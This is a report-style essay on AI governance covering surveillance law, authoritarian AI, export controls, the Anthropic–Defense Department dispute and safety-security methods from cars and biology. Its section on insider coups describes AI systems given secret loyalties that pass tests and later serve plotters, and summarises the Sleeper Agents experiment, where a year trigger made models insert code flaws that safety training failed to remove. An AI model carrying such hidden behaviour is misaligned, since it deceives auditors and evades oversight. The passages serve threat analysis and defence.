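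Repression is the hardest case for a governance framework because a government can defeat several safeguards at once. It intends the harm, so better testing only helps it. It can change the law, so a duty to act lawfully may not stop it. It also appoints and funds the regulators. To limit this last problem, the EU AI Act requires independent supervisors for police face recognition. But Article 99(8) lets each country decide how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a police force that breaks the rules may face no fine.

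### The exclusions for national security and defence

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to any kind of body, including a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. The exclusion covers the whole Act, including its bans on social scoring and some biometric identification. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators had limited room to regulate these systems.

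The exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 explains that law enforcement and public security are not among these, so the commander can't avoid the Act by calling a peaceful march a security threat. A supplier that sells the same tool to police and intelligence agencies must also comply. But an intelligence agency could run the same footage through the same tool for national security, and that use would fall outside the Act. The Act doesn't define national security, which gives a government wide discretion over which agency does the work.

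The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It applies mainly to the state, because Article 3(1) covers public authorities and private bodies acting for them. Under Article 3(2), however, a country need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". That wording is looser than the AI Act's, because an activity can relate to national security and also serve other purposes. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

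Article 3(2) still requires the excluded activities to comply with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions. This adds little protection, since those countries already had human-rights obligations, but it prevents a government from citing the exclusion as permission to ignore them.

| Who compiles the protest list | EU AI Act | Framework Convention on AI | European Convention on Human Rights |
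|---|---|---|---|
| Police keeping order | Applies | Applies where ratified, unless the country treats the work as national security | Applies |
| Intelligence agency, for national security only | Excluded by Article 2(3) | The country may exclude it under Article 3(2) | Applies |
| Army, for national defence | Excluded by Article 2(3) | Excluded by Article 3(4) | Applies, though Article 15 allows some exceptions in war or emergency |

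### What law is left?

The last column of the table matters most for the marchers. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this online, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The judges objected to the use of such an intrusive tool against a peaceful protester, whether or not it had identified him correctly.

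Russia had left the convention by then, so the ruling did little for Russian protesters, but it is a useful precedent in the countries that remain. The court also lets people challenge some secret surveillance laws without proving that anyone watched them. This partly solves the problem that people on a secret list don't know they are on it.

Other EU law covers more security work than the AI Act does. In 2020, in a case brought by the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security when it orders phone companies to keep their customers' data. If a security agency collects the data itself, without going through the companies, the limits come from national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights instead.

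In the United States the main limits are constitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get someone's past movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought location data from brokers without one. Much of that data used to be of limited use because nobody had time to go through it. A language model that can combine millions of people's purchases, movements and posts into profiles makes old, lawful forms of collection far more intrusive, so restricting a government to "lawful use" limits it less than the phrase suggests.

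### Does AI make repression work?

The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combskined records of local unrest with government contracts for face-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more face-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

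Showing that the purchases worked is harder. Officials buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. In places that had already invested heavily in face recognition, weather that normally favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

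They also found that the repression helped the industry. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes this as a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and spending on it increases innovation.

The weather test measures the effect on unrest indirectly, and the records of unrest come from news reports. If officials who bought cameras also tightened control of the local press, some of the apparent fall in protest could be a fall in reporting. Places that bought more AI may also have policed protests more effectively in other ways. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is therefore stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest.

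*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) is much more doubtful about AI's value to dictators. It describes a "calibration dilemma": a system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more people who posed no threat, which causes anger. A high threshold avoids that anger but misses opponents.

Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents would organise a protest, and a system flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would catch 900 organisers and 99,990 other people. If officials raised the threshold so that the system flagged 50% of organisers and 0.01% of everyone else, it would catch 500 organisers and about 1,000 other people. The regime therefore has to choose between angering about 100,000 people who were not organisers and leaving half the organisers free.

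Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is China's zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, people protested across the country in November 2022, and Beijing abandoned most of the controls in December.

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma": the more repressive a state is, the less its AI can learn from its citizens' behaviour, because frightened people hide what they think. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumption that AI favours autocracies.

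The two main studies conflict on whether AI makes an authoritarian government more stable. Beraja and colleagues describe a system that can sustain itself, while Anastasopoulos and Lian describe one that keeps provoking its own crises. Part of the conflict arises because they discuss somewhat different technologies. The calibration dilemma concerns predictions about what people might do, whereas face recognition at a march identifies people who were there. Face recognition also has a threshold and makes mistakes, but the police aren't using it to search for 1,000 people among 10 million.

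A prediction system can also deter people even if it works poorly. Anastasopoulos and Lian write about a "panopticon bluff", and the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* explains that rulers benefit when citizens believe surveillance sees everything. If people stay home because they fear what the cameras can do, unrest will fall just as Beraja and colleagues found. If the bluff failed later, data that end in 2020 wouldn't show it.

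Zero-Covid is a weak test of the dilemma, though. People were protesting mainly against lockdowns, most of which human officials enforced, and the government also had economic reasons to drop them. The protesters won a change of policy, but journalists reported that police used phone data and face recognition to track down some of them after the demonstrations.

The dilemma also depends on a government caring whether it punishes the wrong people. China's government seems to have cared very little in Xinjiang. According to Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a policing platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning detention camps. A government that faces little organised opposition, or can crush it, can choose a very low threshold.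 AI's errors therefore protect a restless majority better than they protect a small persecuted minority.

### Export controls

If a state won't restrain itself, others can try to keep the technology from it. In October 2019, because of abuses in Xinjiang, the US government put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. They included the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

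In 2021, the EU revised its rules on exporting "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Article 5 of the regulation can require a licence for cyber-surveillance products not on the EU's control list if they may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Unlike the AI Act, this rule depends on the customer's purpose, which is what matters in the case of the protest list.

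Its definition is narrow, however, covering only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Phone-hacking software fits easily. The European Commission's 2024 guidance accepts that face recognition can qualify in some circumstances, such as analysing stored video. But a supplier could argue that its tool falls outside the definition because it was designed to find robbers.

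Export controls also don't cover domestic sales, and they work badly once a country can build the technology itself. Chinese police still had cameras after the American restrictions. China now exports face recognition, and Beraja and colleagues later found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only systems that are supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. A European company may build a system that Article 5 bans and sell it only abroad, unless export law forbids the sale.

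### What should a supplier check?

The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to look for harm their products may contribute to, use whatever influence they have to prevent it, and consider ending a business relationship if they can't. The supplier of the police tool would need to ask how the force handles protests, use the contract to limit searches, and keep some way to check whether the force obeys those limits.

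The principles are not law. The EU's corporate due diligence directive makes parts of them binding on very large companies, but in 2026 the EU reduced the number of companies covered and delayed the duties until 2029. The directive also does little about misuse by governments, because it covers a company's suppliers and some distribution of its products but not what customers do with them. For example, a camera maker may have to investigate a mine that supplies its metal, but not a police force that buys its cameras.

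Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows what voluntary checks can achieve. In August the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's services. It could do this because the unit was using Microsoft's computers. But the company found out from journalists, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first story.

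One supplier's refusal to sell also has limited effect when others are willing to. Amazon paused sales of face recognition to American police in 2020 and later extended the pause indefinitely. Clearview AI kept selling police a search tool built on billions of photographs taken from the internet.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The largest test of contract terms so far began in late 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control). The Defense Department, also called the Department of War, wanted to deploy Claude more widely and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*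 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

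Hegseth then made the designation under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
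| Ruling | For Anthropic: unlawful retaliation for its speech, and no fair hearing | For the department, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The designation is set aside | The designation stands |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". In a four-page memorandum justifying its designation of the company as a risk, the department described Anthropic as hostile and warned of hidden access to its models. The government's lawyers later retreated from the claim about hidden access. The day after the designation, the department told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

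The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic can't switch off a model the department already has, but the majority said that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

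Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the words around "manipulate" in the law, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deception, and an open restriction in a contract is not deceptive. Her reading is better because it distinguishes a supplier who states a restriction in advance from one who plants a hidden fault. What matters most to a customer is being able to see the problem and buy elsewhere, which is possible only when the restriction is open.

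In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

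### Who should decide?

Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, compares Claude with an aircraft, arguing that Boeing doesn't tell the air force where it may fly. In an interview reproduced by CDR Salamander (2026) in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, Michael describes asking Anthropic what would happen if a hypersonic missile left two minutes to respond. He says Anthropic's answer was to call the company, which Anthropic denies. Even if Anthropic is right about the exchange, Michael has a strong argument. Voters can remove a president, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an attack.

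Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. This is similar to an aircraft maker stating how fast a plane can safely fly. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

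The argument about democratic control is weaker for domestic surveillance than for missile defence. Voters can hold a government to account only if they can organise and criticise it without fear, and mass surveillance threatens their ability to do so. A government that watches its critics may also interpret the law in its own favour. But Anthropic's limit is a poor permanent answer, since the next supplier may have worse values or none. Congress should decide which kinds of surveillance AI makes unacceptable, and courts should enforce its decision. Until then, a supplier should be free to refuse, and the department should be free to buy from someone else. The dispute was about the punishment, and Judge Lin noted that nobody contested the department's right to choose its supplier.

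The case also shows that a contract term can do little by itself. Lin's order describes Anthropic's policy as "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't see or block the department's requests, so officials could have broken the terms without its knowledge. A worried employee might still be able to cite the terms, or a court to enforce them. But Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was poised to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

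### Could a few insiders seize power?

A repressive government has traditionally needed many people to carry out its orders. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article listed on the Journal of Democracy's page for Jie (Jason) Lian, argues that this dependence is a further limit on AI, because "seeing is not enforcing" and the people who enforce can shirk or disobey. This happened in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some officers held back, lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome to citizens' resistance and the soldiers' half-hearted obedience.

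Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that advanced AI could remove a protection against coups. Leaders need the consent of soldiers, officials and analysts, but would no longer need it if AI systems could do those people's work. The plotters could be a head of state, military officers or the managers of an AI company.

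Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could be used to seize power. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Someone could give systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests and serve the plotters later. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons, hack or persuade. A plot might combine all three. For example, an AI company's chief could secretly build loyalty into models that an army then buys for its drones.

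The main proposed safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to follow the law rather than one person. Independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and developers would secure the training process against their own senior staff. Several bodies, including legislators and courts, would have access to powerful systems, so that neither the executive nor any single company had a monopoly. Governments would also buy military AI from more than one supplier.

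These proposals address a threat that most governance documents barely mention, and they rightly treat the person in charge as a possible attacker.

There is good reason to introduce safeguards of this kind while the danger is still speculative, since they will be much harder to introduce once a leader depends on obedient systems. The timing is uncertain because coups require more than the planning and coding that AI systems can do. They also require people or machines that can occupy buildings and arrest opponents, and humans still control most armed force. Rivals may also have AI. Armies could take many years to hand over so much work to machines that human refusal no longer matters.

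The evidence for secret loyalties is stronger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that an auditor who only sees a model behave well could miss a hidden behaviour like this one. It doesn't show that anyone has done this in a real product, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

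Some of the safeguards also create risks. Giving more people access to a powerful model makes a monopoly less likely but theft or terrorism more likely. A military model that refuses unlawful orders could also refuse a lawful one by mistake, which is a version of Michael's complaint about Anthropic. In principle, though, such a model would be compatible with "all lawful uses", since it would refuse only what the law already forbids.

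In a coup, though, the plotters usually claim to be acting legally. Yoon issued a formal decree, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him. A model guarding the parliament that night would have had to decide within minutes whether the decree was valid. A model trained to defer to the president would have helped him, while one trained to judge for itself would have given a machine, and indirectly its developers, a say in who governs the country. Davidson and colleagues' proposal therefore needs rules that legislators set in advance, such as a ban on using AI systems to keep lawmakers out of parliament, whoever gives the order.

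## How do other fields manage accidents and deliberate harm together?

Many fields have long had to protect people from both accidents and deliberate harm. Car engineers use separate standards for the two, while some safety engineers use a single method for every cause of harm. Biologists have separate rules for accidents and theft, plus a review of research that could cause harm through accident or misuse.

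### Three standards for one crash

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway for no good reason and the lorry behind hits it. The car industry applies different standards depending on why the car braked.

| Why the car braked | Standard | What engineers must ask |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged radar chip reported an obstacle that wasn't there | ISO 26262 | How could parts or software malfunction? |
| The camera worked, but the software mistook a picture of a pedestrian on a van for a real one | ISO 21448 | When is a working design not good enough? |
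| Someone broke into the car's network and sent a false braking command | ISO/SAE 21434 | Who could attack the car, and how easily? |

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well the driver could regain control. Higher ratings bring stricter requirements.

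ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm that occurs without any malfunction. Engineers look for conditions that could mislead the car, such as low sun or a picture on a van, and they must estimate the risk from dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver looking at a phone and failing to take over in time.

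Under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), engineers list what is worth protecting in the car and work out how an attacker could reach it. They rate each risk by how feasible the attack is and how much damage it would do. They use feasibility instead of how often a situation arises, which makes sense because attackers can choose their moment. If a lorry is dangerously close behind for only 1% of the driving time, a faulty chip will usually raise a false alarm during the other 99%, but an attacker who can see the road will wait until the lorry is there to trigger one.

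The safety and cybersecurity standards for road vehicles are linked in a few places. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain effective communication between safety engineers and related disciplines. Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, notes that this requirement appears under safety culture, with cybersecurity as an example, and that an annex, which is only guidance, describes where the two kinds of work might meet. ISO/SAE 21434 has a firmer link because it takes its injury severity scale from ISO 26262. Safety and security teams can therefore agree on how bad a crash would be even if they estimate its likelihood differently.

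The standards still don't clearly cover some deliberate misuse. ISO 21448 excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. GlobalSpec's summary of the final draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an attack has to compromise a property such as the integrity of something valuable. A fake hand arguably compromises the integrity of the sensor's reading, but a carmaker could say that nobody hacked anything. The stalking officer, an authorised user who deliberately breaks the rules, would fall into the same gap. The EU's new bans on nudifier systems take the better approach, because they count simple ways of getting round a safeguard as foreseeable misuse.

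The case for joining safety and security rests more on incidents and engineering arguments than on crash statistics. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, reaching its brakes and transmission through the entertainment system. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A safety team could reasonably have thought the entertainment system harmless because its failure would not injure anyone, while a security team might have noticed the connection but not known what the brakes would do. *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, argues that treating the two separately is no longer feasible for this kind of reason.

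Methods from one standard can also be used in another. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the improvement cycle from ISO 21448 to examine which parts of a vehicle would fail if an attacker compromised some of its sensors. This works because a misleading picture on a van and a picture that an attacker projects onto the road can fool a camera in the same way. A car that checks its camera against its radar has some protection from both.

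Handling accidents and deliberate harm together also creates problems. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) argues that having to satisfy all three standards makes certification much more complex. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites a criticism that ISO/SAE 21434 stays abstract. The goals can also conflict, because a security team wants to fix a weakness before criminals find it, while a safety team wants time to check that the new software won't cause a crash. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which a fix for a safety flaw opens a new security hole, which then needs its own fix.

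### Starting from the loss

With three standards, engineers first have to decide what kind of problem they have. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that postpones this question. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an accident is a failure of control: something should have kept the system within safe limits and didn't. A broken part is only one possible reason. The analysis has four steps:

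1. List the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, and what information each controller receives.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, and set constraints to prevent it.

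William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, which includes deliberate causes. Analysts still start with the losses rather than a list of likely attackers. Khlaaf similarly notes that a security threat can be a type of hazard.

Suppose a social network wants to remove posts that incite violence. A program scores each post and removes those with high scores. If 100 users report a post, the program also removes it until a moderator reviews it. Authors can appeal to the moderators. The network's owner sets the rules and decides how many moderators to hire.

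The losses are that people can't express lawful opinions and that incitement leads to injuries. The main control action is removing a post. The table shows how removal could go wrong because of error, false reports or the owner's own decisions.

| Dangerous control action | Error | False reports | Owner targets dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a lawful post | The program mistakes a news report about violence for incitement | Opponents of a critic report the critic's posts together | The owner adds a protest slogan to the list of banned phrases |
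| Leaving incitement up | The program doesn't understand a local dialect | False reports fill the queue, so moderators never reach the real threats | The owner exempts officials who threaten protesters |
| Acting at the wrong time | The program removes a threat after thousands have read it | Opponents report a call to protest on the eve of the march | The owner removes the call that evening and apologises a week later |
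| Keeping a post down too long | Moderators have a backlog of appeals | Opponents report the post again each time it returns | The owner stops hearing appeals from critics |

False reporting is a realistic risk. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that filed false complaints about activists and other government critics.

A small group can exploit the 100-report rule because it needs to supply only some of the reports. If 50,000 people read a post criticising the president and one in 1,000 reports it out of dislike, the post gets 50 reports and stays up. A group with 60 accounts can raise the total to 110 and get it removed. Raising the limit to 500 would make this harder for the group, but it would also leave more real incitement online.

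A better constraint is that reports can send a post to a moderator but can't remove it on their own. This protects the author from both a crowd of sincerely offended readers and an organised group, and the network doesn't have to work out which one sent the reports. However, some incitement stays up until moderators read it, so the owner has to hire enough of them.

Explaining removals is more difficult. If the network tells authors exactly which words raised their score, they can contest mistakes more easily, but people who want to incite violence also learn what to rephrase. A reasonable compromise is to tell authors which rule they broke and let an independent auditor examine the scoring.

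Neither measure stops the owner from targeting dissidents. That would take a constraint such as a public record of every banned phrase, and a court or regulator that can order the owner to lift a ban. STPA helps analysts notice this need because a diagram of the network alone shows nobody above the owner. Leveson's diagrams usually extend up to regulators and legislators. If the government is pressing the owner to silence its critics, though, a regulator may only add to that pressure.

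The results of STPA also depend on who lists the losses. An owner who wanted to protect the president could write "criticism of the president spreads" in the first step. The same four steps would then expose gaps in the censorship, such as dialects the program doesn't understand, and help the owner close them. STPA can therefore serve good or bad purposes, much like the accuracy tests that make a surveillance tool more effective. Protecting dissidents requires someone other than the owner to choose the losses.

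Engineers already use STPA for cars. SAE, the engineers' association that co-wrote the vehicle cybersecurity standard, has a recommended practice for it, and a German paper, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), uses it to find the conditions that trigger hazards under ISO 21448. Leveson has reported that an early study of the US missile-defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by mistake that the military delayed deployment by six months. That study was about accidents, however, and Leveson invented the method, so her report is not independent. The evidence for STPA-Sec is mostly case studies, often by its advocates. These studies can show that analysts found more problems, but not that fewer people came to harm.

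### Accidents, theft and dangerous knowledge in laboratories

Biologists distinguish between *biosafety*, which reduces the risk of accidental infection or release, and *biosecurity*, which protects dangerous materials and information from theft, misuse and deliberate release. A third concern is *dual-use research*, legitimate work that could also help someone cause harm. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat in nature. The altered virus could have escaped through a torn glove or been stolen. Anyone who read the full method could also have tried to repeat it, and locks and air filters would not have prevented that. Some review therefore has to happen before the experiment, or at least before publication.

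Many precautions protect against both accidents and theft. A good inventory, for instance, reveals a missing vial whether somebody lost it or stole it. Some precautions against accidents, however, make theft easier. A sign naming the pathogen behind a door protects cleaners and firefighters, but it also helps a thief find the pathogen.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work on a biological agent that could seriously damage society by producing one of seven results. These include making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or evade vaccines. The ban applies whether the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" such a result, so it covers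 both a scientist who wants a more contagious virus and one who might create it by accident. This is a good model for AI rules because reviewers can apply it without establishing anyone's motives.

Applicants for federal money must state in writing whether their work could fall under the ban. If it could, the applicant and a committee at their institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the research within the rules. A single independent body then reviews the project and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

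The new system depends on guidance and an independent review body that did not yet exist when the government issued the policy. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. The policy gives them 120 days to issue the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so that deadline is either 17 November or mid-January 2027. Suspect projects stay paused until both are in place, according to *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

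### Can an institution review its own research?

The weakest part of this system is the review by the researcher's own institution. A university that turns down a risky project may lose the grant, and the committee members may have to refuse a colleague. The policy requires at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research under review. It encourages but doesn't require institutions to include local residents.

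Researchers also make the initial judgment about their own work. The independent body may audit up to 25% of their statements that a project is not dangerous. Even at that rate, a false statement has a 75% chance of not being audited. If a researcher makes four false statements, the chance that none is audited is about 32%, assuming each is selected independently at the same rate. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years, so a 25% chance of an audit could still be a strong deterrent. The EU's 2020 assessment list for AI has neither audits nor penalties.

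Outsiders have found it hard to check these committees. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reports criticism that the older institutional biosafety committees worked with little transparency. They had to release the minutes of their meetings only if a member of the public asked. NIH now requires them to publish the minutes. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposed a wider biosafety policy covering all research with biohazards. The draft would require institutions to post committee members' names online and assure NIH in writing that they will comply, according to an NIH comparison (2026). Under the July policy, however, institutions must not release information that could compromise security. Details that help neighbours judge a project's risks may also be useful to a thief.

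Critics of the July policy worry more that it will stop useful work. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy treats some research done under existing safety rules as "dangerous". Its chief strategy officer would prefer investment in safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Vague wording could lead cautious institutions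 to reject harmless projects and let determined researchers argue that theirs are allowed.

The policy also has large gaps. Its ban applies only to federal funding, although institutions that receive federal money must report similar research paid for by others. A separate policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same limit, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A wealthy private laboratory could therefore avoid both policies. The July policy also doesn't ban purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

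It is hard to tell whether this kind of oversight has prevented any disasters, because disasters are rare and the rules keep changing. The U.S. government issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, then replaced them all in 2026. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that reached the full Senate that September, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. That would make the board harder for a new president to abolish, and it might last long enough for someone to measure its effect.

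### When the operator is the danger

In all three fields, people usually assume that the organisation in charge wants to prevent harm. Biosecurity goes furthest in treating its own staff as a possible threat. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The government now vets people who work with the most dangerous agents. If police forces vetted the users of their search tools in the same way, they might catch the officer who uses one to stalk someone.

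They would not prevent the protest list, because the commander who orders it also decides whom to trust. Biologists have faced this problem on a much larger scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already ratified a treaty banning such weapons, and blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Better air filters would have saved the victims but also helped the plant keep producing anthrax unnoticed.

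The car industry offers a more hopeful example. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution only during it. The software did what the company wanted, so a search for malfunctions or hackers would have found nothing wrong. Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and in 2015 American regulators accused the company of cheating. The researchers could run these tests because they could rent the cars. Outsiders usually can't get access to a police force's face-recognition tool, and even if they could, they wouldn't learn from testing it whose faces the police had searched for.

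## Which designs would cover both kinds of harm, and what does each cost?

Carmakers, safety engineers and biologists have methods that cover both accidents and deliberate harm, but these work least well when the organisation in charge is the wrongdoer. Five designs would apply similar ideas to AI:

1. Separate regimes for failure and misuse, with a rule for handing cases over.
2. A misuse module added to an existing trustworthy-AI framework.
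3. A single list of every pathway to a harm, with intent recorded as one property of each.
4. Liability for the harm, whatever anyone intended.
5. Limits on what deployers may use a system for, backed by outside oversight and remedies.

A good design should work when nobody knows what the person intended, when an adversary adapts, and when the deployer is the wrongdoer. Designs also differ in who has to act, how much legitimate use they prevent, and whether anyone can enforce them.

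### Separate regimes

Lin and colleagues, who distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended, suggest separate regulations for each. Safety regulations would cover testing and reliability, while security regulations would cover cybersecurity standards and incident response. Because an attack can also cause an accident, this design would need a rule for moving a case from one set of regulations to the other.

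The National Transportation Safety Board normally leads American air-crash investigations, and it looks for causes rather than culprits. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, finds that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead. The board can continue its own investigation, so a mistaken hand-over doesn't have to end the search for a technical fault.

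Investigators sometimes never learn what a person intended. In 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board considered giving the case to the FBI but kept it after Egypt objected. In 2002, the board concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, without determining why he made them. Egypt blamed a mechanical fault. If the board had needed to determine the motive first, it might never have reached a finding.

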